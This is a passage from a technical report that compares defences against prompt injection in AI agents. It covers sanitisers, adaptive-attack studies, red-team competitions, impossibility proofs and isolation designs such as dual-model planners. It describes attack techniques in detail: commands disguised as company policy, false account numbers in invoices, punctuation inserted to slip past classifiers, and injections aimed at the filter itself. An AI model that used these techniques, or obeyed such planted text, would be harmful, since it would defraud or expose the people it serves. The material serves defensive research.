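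### Rewriting with a language model

A larger model can read the user's request and write a clean copy of the tool result. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), Wang, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to do this.

1. They took 19,000 samples from Alpaca, a public dataset in which each of these samples pairs a request with a text to work on.
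2. They kept one clean copy of each sample, for which the correct output is the text unchanged.
3. They made three attacked copies of each by inserting an instruction from another sample at the start, at the end or at a random point in between. The correct output is the text without the insertion.
4. They cut some of the texts short. Early versions of the filter tended to delete an injection and then invent an ending, and these samples taught it to stop where the text stops.

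Many tools return JSON, a format of named fields, and a rewriter can easily break its structure. DataFilter therefore cleans each field separately, and software then reassembles the JSON.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, DataFilter cut the standard attack's success rate from 42.2% to 0.2%, while utility without attacks fell from 81.4% to 79.4%. An earlier version of the filter that wasn't given the user's request stopped every attack in the benchmark by deleting anything that resembled an instruction, including harmless instructions that the tasks needed.

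DataFilter works poorly when the user's message is very long. In InjecAgent, a benchmark of single tool results with planted instructions, the user's message also contains tool descriptions and policies, so the developer has to extract the user's request and give the filter only that.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool-output firewall that needs no training. The firewall gives an ordinary language model the user's task and the tool result, with an instruction to remove any injected request unrelated to the task. The model returns a cleaned copy of the result and a brief explanation.

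With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the firewall cut the standard attack's success rate from 57.7% to zero. Utility without attacks fell from 83% to 74% in the main results, though the appendix lists 68% with the firewall. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found nine tasks in which utility repeatedly dropped. The firewall had removed something the agent needed in two of them, and the agent had made a mistake in the other seven. They also tried adding a filter that strips unnecessary private data from tool calls. Using both lowered utility to 58%, and the firewall alone had already reduced attack success to zero.

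The firewall did less well on Agent Security Bench, where it cut the success rate of an attack that combines several stock techniques from 68.75% to 16.33%. Many of that benchmark's attacker tools do ordinary-looking work, so the firewall finds nothing to remove, but the benchmark counts any use of them as a successful attack.

### Watching what a model attends to

PISanitizer, a method by Geng and colleagues, deliberately lets a separate copy of Llama follow the injected instructions. This copy has no tools and is used only to find the words that influence it.

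1. Software tells the model to do whatever the document asks, and the model produces a single token.
2. The software reads how much attention that token paid to each token of the document. It averages the attention heads in each layer and keeps the highest layer average for each token.
3. It smooths these scores along the text, because an injected instruction is normally a run of neighbouring words, and groups nearby peaks.
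4. If the strongest group exceeds a threshold, the software deletes that stretch of text. It repeats the process up to five times, in case there are several injections.

Stronger commands should produce a stronger signal, so an attacker who makes an injected instruction more forceful also makes it easier to find. Harmless facts should score low because the model isn't trying to answer the user's question at this point. When Geng and colleagues used the user's question as the prompt instead, the sanitiser deleted facts needed for the answer.

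Across six LongBench datasets, a combination of standard attacks succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B in 27% to 97% of cases without a defence and in at most 1% with PISanitizer. The sanitiser removed an average of 0.81 tokens from clean documents. When documents contained an attack, it removed 90% of the injected tokens, and 80% of the tokens it removed were injected. Stray deletions reduced quality most on code, which scored 0.37 under attack compared with 0.42 for clean input.

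Most of these tests involved answering questions, summarising, or completing code rather than using tools. The only agent test was on InjecAgent, where attack success fell from 37% to 2%, but that benchmark doesn't measure utility.

### Comparing sentences with the request

Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) propose SONAR in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*. SONAR looks for sentences that don't fit with the user's request. It uses a small natural language inference model, which outputs separate probabilities that one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

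1. SONAR splits the document into sentences. For each one, it computes an alignment score, the probability that the request implies the sentence minus the probability that it contradicts it. It also computes the probability that the sentence contradicts the request.
2. It converts both scores into standard deviations from the document's own average and combines them, so that low alignment and high contradiction both count as suspicious. In a manual where typical sentences have a contradiction score of 0.02, an injected command stands out at 0.20.
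3. Sentences more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average suspicion become seeds, as do sentences that read like commands. If there are no seeds, the most suspicious sentence becomes one.
4. It extends the seeds to neighbouring sentences that also fit the request poorly, and removes everything between the first and last sentence in the resulting block.
5. It links adjacent sentences that support each other and removes those closely linked to a seed. This catches filler that belongs to the attack but looks neutral on its own.
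6. It joins the remaining sentences in their original order.

Because step 3 always produces a seed, any document of two or more sentences loses at least one, even if it is clean. Datta and colleagues found that this hardly affects performance on their tasks. It would matter more for a short invoice, where the sentence that differs most from the rest may be the one with the account number. In step 4, hostile sentences at the top and bottom of an email could also cause SONAR to delete the real invoice between them.

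Datta and colleagues report that SONAR cut attack success to nearly zero on three benchmarks, including BIPIA, and outperformed nine other defences. These tests measured a model's answers to text tasks, not an agent's tool calls.

### When to sanitise

These methods all clean every piece of untrusted input, but the added time and expense are modest. Wang and colleagues estimate that DataFilter adds under 0.6 seconds and $0.0005 to an AgentDojo task. PISanitizer takes about 1.8 seconds for a document of several thousand tokens.

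The bigger drawback is that sanitising can damage harmless text. *CausalArmor* (February 2026) reduces this risk by sanitising only when untrusted text appears to drive an action. But harmless text can also drive an action. For example, a genuine invoice determines the amount and account for a payment that the employee asked for.

### Why the scores don't make a ranking

The table collects results from fixed attacks, in per cent. Each pair of numbers gives the figure without the defence and then with it.

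| Defence | Agent's model | Benchmark and attack | Attack success rate | Utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommandSans* | GPT-4o | AgentDojo, standard | 34.7 → 3.5 | 69.1 → 77.3 |
| DataFilter | GPT-4o | AgentDojo, standard | 42.2 → 0.2 | 81.4 → 79.4 |
| Tool-output firewall | GPT-4o | AgentDojo, standard | 57.7 → 0.0 | 83.0 → 74.1 |
| SPILLWAY, with its destination check | GPT-4o mini and two Qwen models | AgentDojo, standard | 30.5 → 0.0 | 54.0 → 52.2 |
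| PISanitizer | Llama-3.1-8B | InjecAgent, enhanced | 37 → 2 | Not measured |

The first three rows list the same model name, benchmark and attack, yet the undefended agent's attack success rate ranges from 35% to 58%. Part of the gap comes from averaging. Bhagwatkar and colleagues weight AgentDojo's four settings equally, while Das and colleagues weight every case equally, so the office workspace accounts for more than half of their average. Weighting the settings equally would raise their undefended figure from 35% to 47%. Wang and colleagues also used a different release of GPT-4o than Bhagwatkar and colleagues did.

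Measurements on InjecAgent differ about tenfold. Its enhanced attack adds a stock phrase telling the model to ignore earlier instructions. Wang and colleagues found that this attack succeeded against undefended GPT-4o in 38.6% of cases, while Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured 3.8% and Das and colleagues 3.5%.

The benchmarks also have faults. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that Agent Security Bench forces the attacker's tools into the set the agent has chosen. When they let the agent choose freely, attack success without any defence fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. In AgentDojo, some injections overwrite information the task needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attack. Fixing this and some overly strict scoring raised an undefended agent's utility under attack from 61% to 72%.

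Comparisons are more informative when one team runs several defences in the same set-up, but the choice of test still matters. Geng and colleagues ran DataFilter on their long documents, a use it wasn't designed for. The combined attack succeeded in up to 30% of cases, depending on the dataset. Even without an attack, accuracy at finding the right passage fell from 100% to 33%. The AgentDojo figures are more relevant to a supplier inbox full of short emails.

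### Injecting the sanitiser

A sanitiser that follows instructions can be attacked in the same way as the agent, since it reads the same hostile text. Das and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-4, using the prompt that had produced their training labels. In an email, they told any model looking for instructions to skip certain marked passages, then hid the real instruction in one of them. GPT-4 returned the email with nothing tagged, so the instruction would have reached any agent it was guarding.

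CommandSans uses a small encoder because an encoder can't carry out requests, so an instruction in an email can't make it stop flagging injections. An attacker can still find wording that the encoder or SONAR's inference model mislabels, and hand-written rules can also miss unfamiliar phrasing.

DataFilter is a generative model, and its resistance to injection comes from training. Wang and colleagues tested it with injections aimed at the filter itself, including some that presented the attacker's instruction as the clean data it should return. On SEP, a benchmark of general text tasks with planted requests, these attacks succeeded 72.2% of the time against undefended GPT-4o and 1.0% of the time with DataFilter. On AgentDojo, the rate fell from 15.7% to zero. The researchers wrote these attacks by hand, and automated searches for effective wording succeed much more often. The tool-output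 firewall has no such training, so it depends on how well its underlying model resists injection.

PISanitizer avoids the problem because its design assumes the model will obey injected instructions. It discards the token the model generates and uses only the attention scores.

A hijacked rewriter can do more harm than one that misses an attack, because it produces the text that the agent will read. If it processes several emails from a mailbox search together, a hostile email could make it change the account number in a genuine invoice. Cleaning each email separately prevents this. Software can also compare the output with the original and reject any version that contains new or reordered words, which limits a hijacked rewriter to deleting text. CommandSans, PISanitizer and SONAR can only delete text, and SPILLWAY inserts only fixed placeholders.

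### The three supplier emails

The designs of these sanitisers suggest how each would handle the three hostile emails, although none of the published tests used them.

The hidden-text email is the easiest case. If its instructions survive normalisation, CommandSans should tag them because they address an AI, and DataFilter and the firewall should identify them as irrelevant to the employee's request. The instructions also give PISanitizer and SONAR a strong signal. SPILLWAY would remove them if the wording matched one of its rules.

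The company-rule email is much harder to clean. It states a policy without mentioning AI, and CommandSans is trained to ignore instructions meant for people, so it would probably keep the sentence. DataFilter or the firewall might remove it, since the employee didn't ask the assistant to copy anyone in. But sending payment records to an auditor could also look like a normal part of paying an invoice. SONAR has the same problem, because the rule doesn't contradict a request to pay invoices. PISanitizer could catch it if its model treats the policy as a command.

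The false-account email contains no instruction for a sanitiser to remove. Of the defences here, only SPILLWAY has a rule aimed at this kind of fraud, and it looks for a claim that the payee's details have changed. Two attacks still succeeded in a held-out set of 144 banking cases, which used attack texts optimised against a different defence. The rule wouldn't apply to an email that lists the attacker's account as though the supplier had always used it, because that email doesn't claim that anything has changed. The rule would also remove a supplier's genuine notice that it has changed banks, so an employee would have to confirm the new account before the assistant could pay it.

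## Why cleaning fails against adversarial phrasing

The company-rule and false-account emails are hard for every sanitiser because they break the argument for cleaning itself. That argument has three premises:

1. Data contains no legitimate instructions, so a filter can remove every instruction it finds.
2. A filter can recognise an instruction from the text.
3. Text without instructions is harmless.

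If all three held, better training would eventually produce a filter that stops every injection. They hold for most of what an agent reads, which helps explain the good results against fixed attacks, but attackers can look for the cases where they don't.

### A README the user wants followed

Das and colleagues take the first premise from computer security, and they say only that data should "generally" contain no executable instructions. A README, which explains how to install and run a piece of software, is an obvious exception. A developer who asks a coding agent to set up a project wants the agent to follow the README.

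Suppose an attacker adds a step to the README that downloads a script from somewhere else. Like the genuine steps, it is an instruction that looks relevant to the request. Removing all instructions would make the task impossible, and a filter that keeps the relevant ones will probably keep the attacker's too. Checking the tool that fetched the file doesn't help either. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, points out that a GitHub connector can pass its malware checks and still load a poisoned README into the model's context.

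CommandSans seems to avoid the problem by removing only instructions to an AI, so the steps in a README written for people survive. But an attacker can address instructions to people too. In one of the sanitiser's training samples, an email asks a man called John to pay money into the sender's bank account, then adds a note telling his email assistant to forward his bank statements. The label marks only the note. That is correct if John reads his own mail, but if an assistant pays his bills, the request to John is the instruction that leads it to send the money.

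*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* splits the defence into two tasks, identifying new instructions in the data and then deciding which of them the agent should follow. It treats even a precise definition of the separation between instructions and data as an open research question.

### A request phrased as a company rule

An instruction to copy an auditor on emails may be a legitimate rule or an attack, depending on whether its author has the authority to give it. A filter that reads only the text gives the same answer whether the instruction comes from the company's finance director or a stranger, so it is wrong in one of the two cases. Checking the sender's address helps if it hasn't been forged, but not if the director forwarded a message containing the stranger's instruction.

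An instruction phrased as a rule also lacks the usual clues. It describes what someone requires, so it needs no imperative verb or mention of AI. Nasr and colleagues found that an automated search arrived at this style on its own. Against one detector, it produced a note claiming that company policy required deleting a certain file whenever somebody rescheduled a meeting. Offices often send notices like this, and the researchers concluded that detectors couldn't flag such text without raising many more false alarms.

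*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes whether an injection is present from whether it succeeds. A detector trained to separate clean inputs from injected ones may learn the typical wording of attacks without learning whether a passage will control the model's response. An attacker can then avoid that wording and still control the response.

### A false account number

The false-account email is a counterexample to the third premise. It contains no instruction, and the harm comes from the employee's own request to pay the invoice. A filter that deleted account numbers would stop the fraud, but it would also stop every genuine payment.

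The filter would need the supplier's real account number to detect the false one, and that number is in the company's records, not in the email. A larger filter or more training data wouldn't supply it. The false-account email is therefore a different kind of failure from the company-rule email, which a filter might sometimes catch.

### What a weaker filter can detect

Filters also have mathematical limits, although the proofs depend heavily on their assumptions. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain hostile prompts from innocent ones.

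The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of locking a message quickly so that opening it takes a long computation. The version in the proof starts with a number r, squares it t times and keeps only the remainder after division by n:

r^(2^t) mod n

Anyone can compute r^(2^t) mod n by repeated squaring. A person who knows the two prime factors p and q of n can take a shortcut by first replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, with n = 77 = 7 × 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the slow method needs ten squarings. With the shortcut, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. In practice, n is far too large to factorise and t is very large, so only the person who chose the primes can get the answer quickly.

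The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker chooses the primes, computes the answer with the shortcut and uses it as a key to encrypt a harmful instruction.
2. A text generator writes an innocent-looking prompt. Generators like this use random numbers to choose each word, and the attacker replaces those numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted instruction. Both look random, so the resulting text looks like any other.
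3. The target model works backwards from the words to the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out.
4. The filter can't afford t squarings, so it can't distinguish the prompt from ordinary text.

Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters that rewrite prompts, which is closer to sanitising. The extension also assumes a watermark, a hidden pattern in the text, that survives any edit the filter may make.

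Several assumptions limit what this means for agents. Time-lock puzzles have to exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. Innocent prompts have to be varied enough to hide the numbers. Above all, the target model has to look for hidden puzzles in its input, and the researchers acknowledge that such a model may be contrived. They also study users who extract harmful content from an untrusted model, not strangers who email an agent. An ordinary agent doesn't decode its mail this way, and an attacker who wanted it to would have to include a visible request, which a filter could catch.

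The theorem therefore gives no estimate of how often a real sanitiser fails, but it does identify a real weakness, which is that a small filter is less capable than the large model behind it. CommandSans is a small encoder, while the agents it protects may be able to run code. Graves's tests with invisible characters showed a simple version of this gap, since models with a Python tool could decode text that they otherwise mostly ignored. A filter as capable as the agent would close the gap, but it would usually be open to injection itself.

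A second limit concerns the model that makes the decisions. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* asks how well any test could recover the origin of a piece of text from the model's internal representation of it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

Here TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. It is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical representations and 1 if the two never overlap. At a distance of 0.98, the best possible test would still be wrong 1% of the time. The two sets overlap at the input, because a word has the same representation wherever it comes from. The paper assumes they also overlap in the deeper layers.

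A sanitiser outside the model doesn't face this limit, because the harness can label which text came from an email. The sanitiser must still identify which parts of the email to remove. The theorem also doesn't apply to systems in which separate software decides whether a tool may run.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) offers a more hopeful result, a mathematical bound on the error rate of its detector, AEGIS. AEGIS reads the model's internal activations at several layers and combines the layers' votes. The bound assumes that the layers are independent, but the paper concedes that they may not be, in which case the true error rate could exceed the bound. AEGIS also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed commercial model can't use it.

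### People attacking CommandSans

Das and colleagues invited experts to attack a simple email agent that could read, search and send mail. Each attacker could place one email in the inbox. The agent then received a fixed request to summarise all emails about a particular bank. The attacker won if the agent sent the summaries to an outside address or sent certain malicious content to another person.

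The attackers had the source code and a description of the agent, but not the sanitiser's trained weights. They could switch the defence off to practise, and the interface showed them which words the sanitiser had removed.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.37% | 98.03% |
| CommandSans | 2.82% | 99.72% |
| CommandSans*, trained after the study | 1.69% | 99.44% |

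Only two strategies worked against CommandSans. In one, attackers put hyphens or other punctuation inside the key words of an instruction. This changed how the tokeniser divided the words, so the classifier missed an instruction that the agent could still read. Das and colleagues retrained the sanitiser on text with random characters inserted, and report that this stopped every variant that had worked. However, the retrained version still let some attacks through.

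In the other strategy, an attacker rewrote the command as a third party's compliance rule, much like the company-rule email. This appeared once in 360 submissions, or 0.28%, although the paper gives it as 1%. Das and colleagues accept that any defence based on detecting instructions has this limitation, but argue that attackers have far fewer options when they can't use explicit instructions.

This is reasonable, and 2.82% is a good result against people who could watch the filter at work. But the one-in-360 figure measures how often these attackers found the wording, not how often it succeeds once found. A fraudster who learns of a successful phrasing can start with it. More training data could cover the hyphen trick because it had a clear pattern, but a compliance rule looks like legitimate office text.

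### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences in October 2025. Their automated attacks repeat the same basic loop, in which software proposes a wording, tries it on the defended system, scores the result and uses the score to improve the next attempt. In the search version, a language model rewrites the best attempts so far. In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacking model also updates its own weights. The researchers also used gradient-based attacks, which calculate what token changes would help, and ran an online competition with more than 500 people.

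| Class of defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks or repeats parts of the prompt, or adds an optimised warning | Over 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 98% for RPO |
| Training | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% for MetaSecAlign, 100% for StruQ and Circuit Breakers |
| Detectors | Label the input or output safe or unsafe | Over 90% for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 71% for PIGuard |
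| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden test to see whether the input changes a model's behaviour | 76% to 95% for MELON, and a bypass in every case for DataSentinel |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly defend against users who try to extract harmful content, so their results are less relevant to agents. The researchers also kept each defence's original type of test, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. The percentages do show that a fixed test can miss most of a defence's weakness. MetaSecAlign had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search reached 96%.

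None of the 12 defences deletes suspect passages and passes on the rest. The detectors come closest to this, because a sanitiser also has to recognise hostile text from its wording. The attacker received the detector's verdict and confidence score after every attempt, which makes a successful attack much easier to find. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks.

DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret phrase and treats the input as hostile if the model fails. An attack used reinforcement learning to find text that passed this check and still redefined the target model's task as detecting spam instead of judging sentiment. The text did this by presenting sentiment as a clue to whether a message was spam. The target model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

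On a subset of scenarios that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The participants also produced 123 successful injections in the strictest detector setting. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, as part of a wider defence.

### Adaptive tests of three sanitisers

DataFilter has been tested against the same kind of search. Wang and colleagues report results on AgentDojo for an attack in which a leading language model, allowed to reason at length, rewrote the injections. The attack succeeded every time against the undefended agent and 83% of the time against DataFilter. It succeeded more often against the other defences in the comparison, including 93% of the time against PromptArmor, which asks a language model to find injections and then deletes them.

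AgentDojo's standard attack had got past DataFilter only 0.2% of the time, so the result depends heavily on who writes the attack. Some successful injections posed as a necessary step of the user's task, the same difficulty the README creates. Utility stayed at 76.3%, so the filter still let normal work through while most attacks got past it.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested their tool-output firewall in three stages on AgentDojo's Slack setting, moving on only when an attack failed. The first stage used an existing AgentDojo attack. The second presented the injection as trustworthy metadata, sometimes next to an obviously malicious decoy for the filter to remove. In the third, a language model that knew about the defence revised the attack up to ten times.

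| Stage | PromptArmor | Tool-output firewall |
|---|---|---|
| Existing attack | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Disguised as metadata | 64.0% | 12.5% |
| Adaptive rewriting | 3.5% | 17.5% |
| Total | 75.5% | 30.0% |

The firewall did far better than PromptArmor on the disguised attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues think this is because it rewrites the whole tool result and explains what it removed, instead of searching for a suspicious passage. But 30% is far above the zero it achieved on the standard benchmark, and the attacker was allowed only ten revisions. The firewall's 30% and DataFilter's 83% don't establish which is safer, because the attackers and tasks were different.

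The firewall's creators similarly argue that high scores on public benchmarks mostly show how weak the attacks are. Their abstract claims perfect security on four such benchmarks, although the firewall let through 16% of attacks on Agent Security Bench. Many of the attacks rely on rigid formats and stock phrases. The firewall's language model had almost the same average uncertainty score on clean Slack results (0.318) as on injected ones (0.321), which the creators take as a sign that the injections were easy to spot. They recommend that researchers stop using InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench for security evaluations and add attacks that adapt to the defence.

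PISanitizer has the best results of the three against adaptive attacks. Geng and colleagues tried six attacks of their own, and none succeeded more than 4% of the time, compared with 35% to 82% without the defence. Four used hand-written tricks, such as repeating the injection in three places or separating its words with filler to break up the attention signal. The other two used gradients to search for a suffix that would lower the attention on the injected words.

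The design gives some reason to expect this, since a more forceful injection is also easier to find. Geng and colleagues optimised an injection both to control the model and to attract little attention, but the two goals conflicted and the attack never succeeded.

However, these were weaker tests. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on the text, using search, reinforcement learning or people. Geng and colleagues used none of those. Their adaptive attacks also targeted question answering, where the attacker wanted a particular answer, rather than an agent with tools. The 4% figure from these tests doesn't show that PISanitizer would pass the test that DataFilter failed.

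### Secrets in a chat model

Deep, Emmons and colleagues ran much longer attacks in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026). They placed three secrets in a chat model's system prompt and had an attacking model try to extract them, with ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. They tested nine configurations, including a baseline with no defence.

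Input sanitisation was the first defence to break, at round 39 (about 390 attempts). In this study, it checked messages against a list of forbidden patterns and then used a language model to screen for injections, so it blocked messages rather than cleaning them. Written security rules in the system prompt broke at round 49, and delimiters around the user's text broke at round 84. Repeating the security rules at both ends of the prompt lasted longest among the defences that relied on the model, breaking at round 277.

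Only configurations with an output filter withstood the attacks. The filter blocked any response that contained text from the system prompt, and the researchers counted no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But they detected leaks the same way the filter did, by looking for exact text. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the count could have missed a response that encoded a secret. Swept AI, the company behind the study, sells this kind of testing.

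The results apply only partly to agents. The attacker typed directly into the chat and read every reply, while a stranger who emails an agent may never see what it does. The model had no tools, and the study left indirect injection to future work. The figure of 390 attempts therefore can't be used to estimate how long an email sanitiser would last. The output filter would also be hard to adapt to agents, because it looked for a short list of secrets, and no such list covers every harmful payment or message.

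The pattern over time is more likely to generalize. Each failed defence had only harmless or minor leaks for a long period, then collapsed within a single round. After 25 rounds, most of the defences still looked strong. A company that tests its agent with a few dozen injections could easily stop before reaching the attack that works.

### What a hundred attempts do

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 2% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

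| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. Sending the same email 100 times to a filter that always gives the same answer gains nothing, but an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula suggests. The formula is still a useful warning about small percentages, especially when an attempt takes no more effort than sending an email.

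Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on the security company Gray Swan's benchmark of attacks on agents, and that the rate rose to around 5% or 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. The formula gives 9.5% for a single-attempt rate of exactly 0.1%, but 5.8% for a rate of 0.06%, which also rounds to 0.1%. Using those two single-attempt rates, an attacker was somewhere between 50 and 100 times as likely to succeed with 100 attempts as with one.

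These figures are from May 2026 and cover one model on one benchmark. They are far lower than the 90% or more that Nasr and colleagues often reached, but the models, tasks and attackers' budgets differed, so the gap doesn't measure progress. The figures also show how well the model and its safeguards resist attacks, not the effect of cleaning the input.

A resistant model makes cleaning more useful, because an injection then has to get past both the filter and the model. Multiplying the two failure rates would exaggerate the benefit, because an attacker can search for wording that gets past both, and a plausible business rule might. Even a 5% chance of success matters when there are many attackers. If 20 fraudsters each had that chance independently, at least one would succeed 64% of the time.

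### What real attackers have

Defenders can fairly object that adaptive tests assume attackers have ample knowledge, feedback and computing power. A fraudster who emails a company doesn't see the sanitiser's confidence score and may not know which model the assistant uses. After a dozen strange invoices, an employee might become suspicious. Wang and colleagues call the attack that beat DataFilter "an unrealistic but useful worst-case scenario", and note that optimised attacks are harder to mount against closed commercial models.

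Nasr and colleagues reply that a security test should measure the defence, not the limits of a particular attacker. They argue that a defence isn't secure in the way encryption is if an attacker can break it with a day's work on a cluster of rented processors. Their results also suggest that detailed knowledge of a defence helps an attacker but isn't always necessary. The MELON defence reruns the agent with a harmless dummy request and looks for tool calls that still appear. The search succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of this mechanism and 95% with full knowledge. In the human competition, people succeeded even with limited information and feedback.

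Attackers can also make most of their attempts in private. Wang and colleagues have released DataFilter for anyone to download, so a fraudster could build a similar email assistant, test thousands of phrasings on it and send the company only the best one. Keeping a filter's weights secret, as Das and colleagues did in their red-teaming, makes this testing harder but doesn't prevent it, because wording that works on one filter may work on another.

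Cleaning is still useful because it blocks stock phrases that anyone can copy, so an attacker must spend time and skill writing for a particular kind of agent. Anthropic also favours inspecting tool results before the model reads them, despite the delay and imperfect protection, because after a successful injection the log may contain only an authorised tool call. A sanitiser protects the supplier assistant well against hostile text sent in bulk to thousands of companies, but much less against a fraudster who has studied this company's suppliers and needs only one false invoice to go through.

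## Keeping untrusted content away from the model that decides

Unlike cleaning, isolation doesn't depend on recognising hostile text. The weakest form leaves an untrusted email in the deciding model's context with a label on it. Stronger designs fix the agent's actions before it opens the email, or give the email to a different model.

### Marking untrusted text inside one prompt

The simplest label is a pair of delimiters, symbols that the harness puts before and after the untrusted text. The system prompt tells the model never to obey anything between them. An attacker who learns the symbols can put the closing one partway through the text, and the model may then treat the rest as trusted.

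*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) uses the name spotlighting for marking untrusted text with delimiters or with one of two stronger methods, datamarking and encoding. Datamarking spreads the mark through the whole text, for example by replacing every space with a rare character. The paper suggests U+E000, a private-use Unicode character that the harness can delete from incoming text before marking it. Encoding converts the whole text into Base64 or a similar code, so it looks nothing like the operator's instructions.

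The researchers wrote 1,000 documents, each with an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. Without a defence, this worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo more than half the time when the task was to summarise the document. Of the three forms of spotlighting, delimiters roughly halved the rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at its tasks, because the model made mistakes decoding the text, but had little effect on GPT-4's performance. These results are now out of date, because adaptive attacks later beat spotlighting more than 95% of the time.

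*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests why the early results were so good. In these email tests, the harness inserted a marker every eight characters. The marker worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger injections, and much less by showing the model where the text came from. The company-rule email contains no such phrase, so spotlighting would probably do little against it.

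Another method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. *Kairos* (2026) compared it with spotlighting on AgentDojo. For one of the three agents tested, sandwiching cut attack success from 28.3% to 14.4%, while the rate with spotlighting was 30.8%. Both methods need only a few extra lines of prompt, and the agent completed nearly as many harmless tasks as it did without them. But with either method, the model that chooses the actions still reads the attacker's text.

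### Choosing the actions first

An agent can also commit to its actions before it reads anything untrusted. AgentDojo includes a simple version of this, in which the model chooses the tools it needs at the start and a filter disables the rest. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested the filter on the benchmark's banking tasks. None of the 576 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks, compared with 86.6% without a defence. The filter also can't prevent misuse of a tool that the task requires. The supplier assistant has to keep its payment tool, so an attacker can still request a payment through a hostile email.

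*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six stricter designs. All six require that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger any action with harmful effects.

| Pattern | How it works | What a hostile document can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads untrusted text, then carries them out | Change the content that the calls carry |
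| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, and software or another model combines the answers | Falsify the answer about itself |
| Dual LLM | A planner calls the tools, and a quarantined model reads the documents | Falsify the values that the planner passes on |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a complete program that calls tools and quarantined models | Falsify values and influence which branch of the program runs |
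| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing that affects the choice of action |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message after turning it into a query | Influence the answer, because this pattern guards against hostile text in the user's message |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate plan-then-execute with an assistant asked to send the day's schedule to the user's boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. A hostile calendar entry can change the text of the email but not its recipient, because the address came from the user. The supplier assistant is more vulnerable because the employee's request doesn't include any account numbers, so the plan has to take them from the incoming email.

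The map-reduce example is an agent that looks for invoices among a user's files. A separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no. An attacker can get a hostile file counted as an invoice, but could have done the same by writing an actual invoice. Reading each document separately also prevents one supplier's email from changing another supplier's figures.

### A planner that never reads the mail

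Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model, the planner, receives the user's request and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text. When it needs something from an email, it sends the question to a quarantined model. Ordinary software stores the answer under a name such as `$ACCOUNT`. The planner can write a call that pays `$ACCOUNT`, and the software fills in the account number when it runs the call.

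The planner has to work with the name instead of the account number because the quarantined model may obey instructions in the email. If the quarantined model returned an instruction in place of the number and the planner read it, the attacker's text would have reached the model with the tools.

Some designs let a few kinds of value back into the planner's context. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler recommends allowing only numbers, choices from a list and non-text objects. In his example, a user needs a raincoat, and a model with few privileges reads the product reviews. The trusted model receives only the identifier of coat 33, and the user confirms the purchase. A dishonest review can still affect which coat the first model picks, but it can't make the trusted model buy something else.

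In the supplier assistant, a check that only requires a number would accept the attacker's account number as well as the supplier's. Requiring a choice from the list of approved suppliers would exclude the attacker's account.

### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines the two-model design with a plan written as code and a record of where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts, which would handle the supplier task as follows.

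1. The planner reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python before the agent has opened any email:

```
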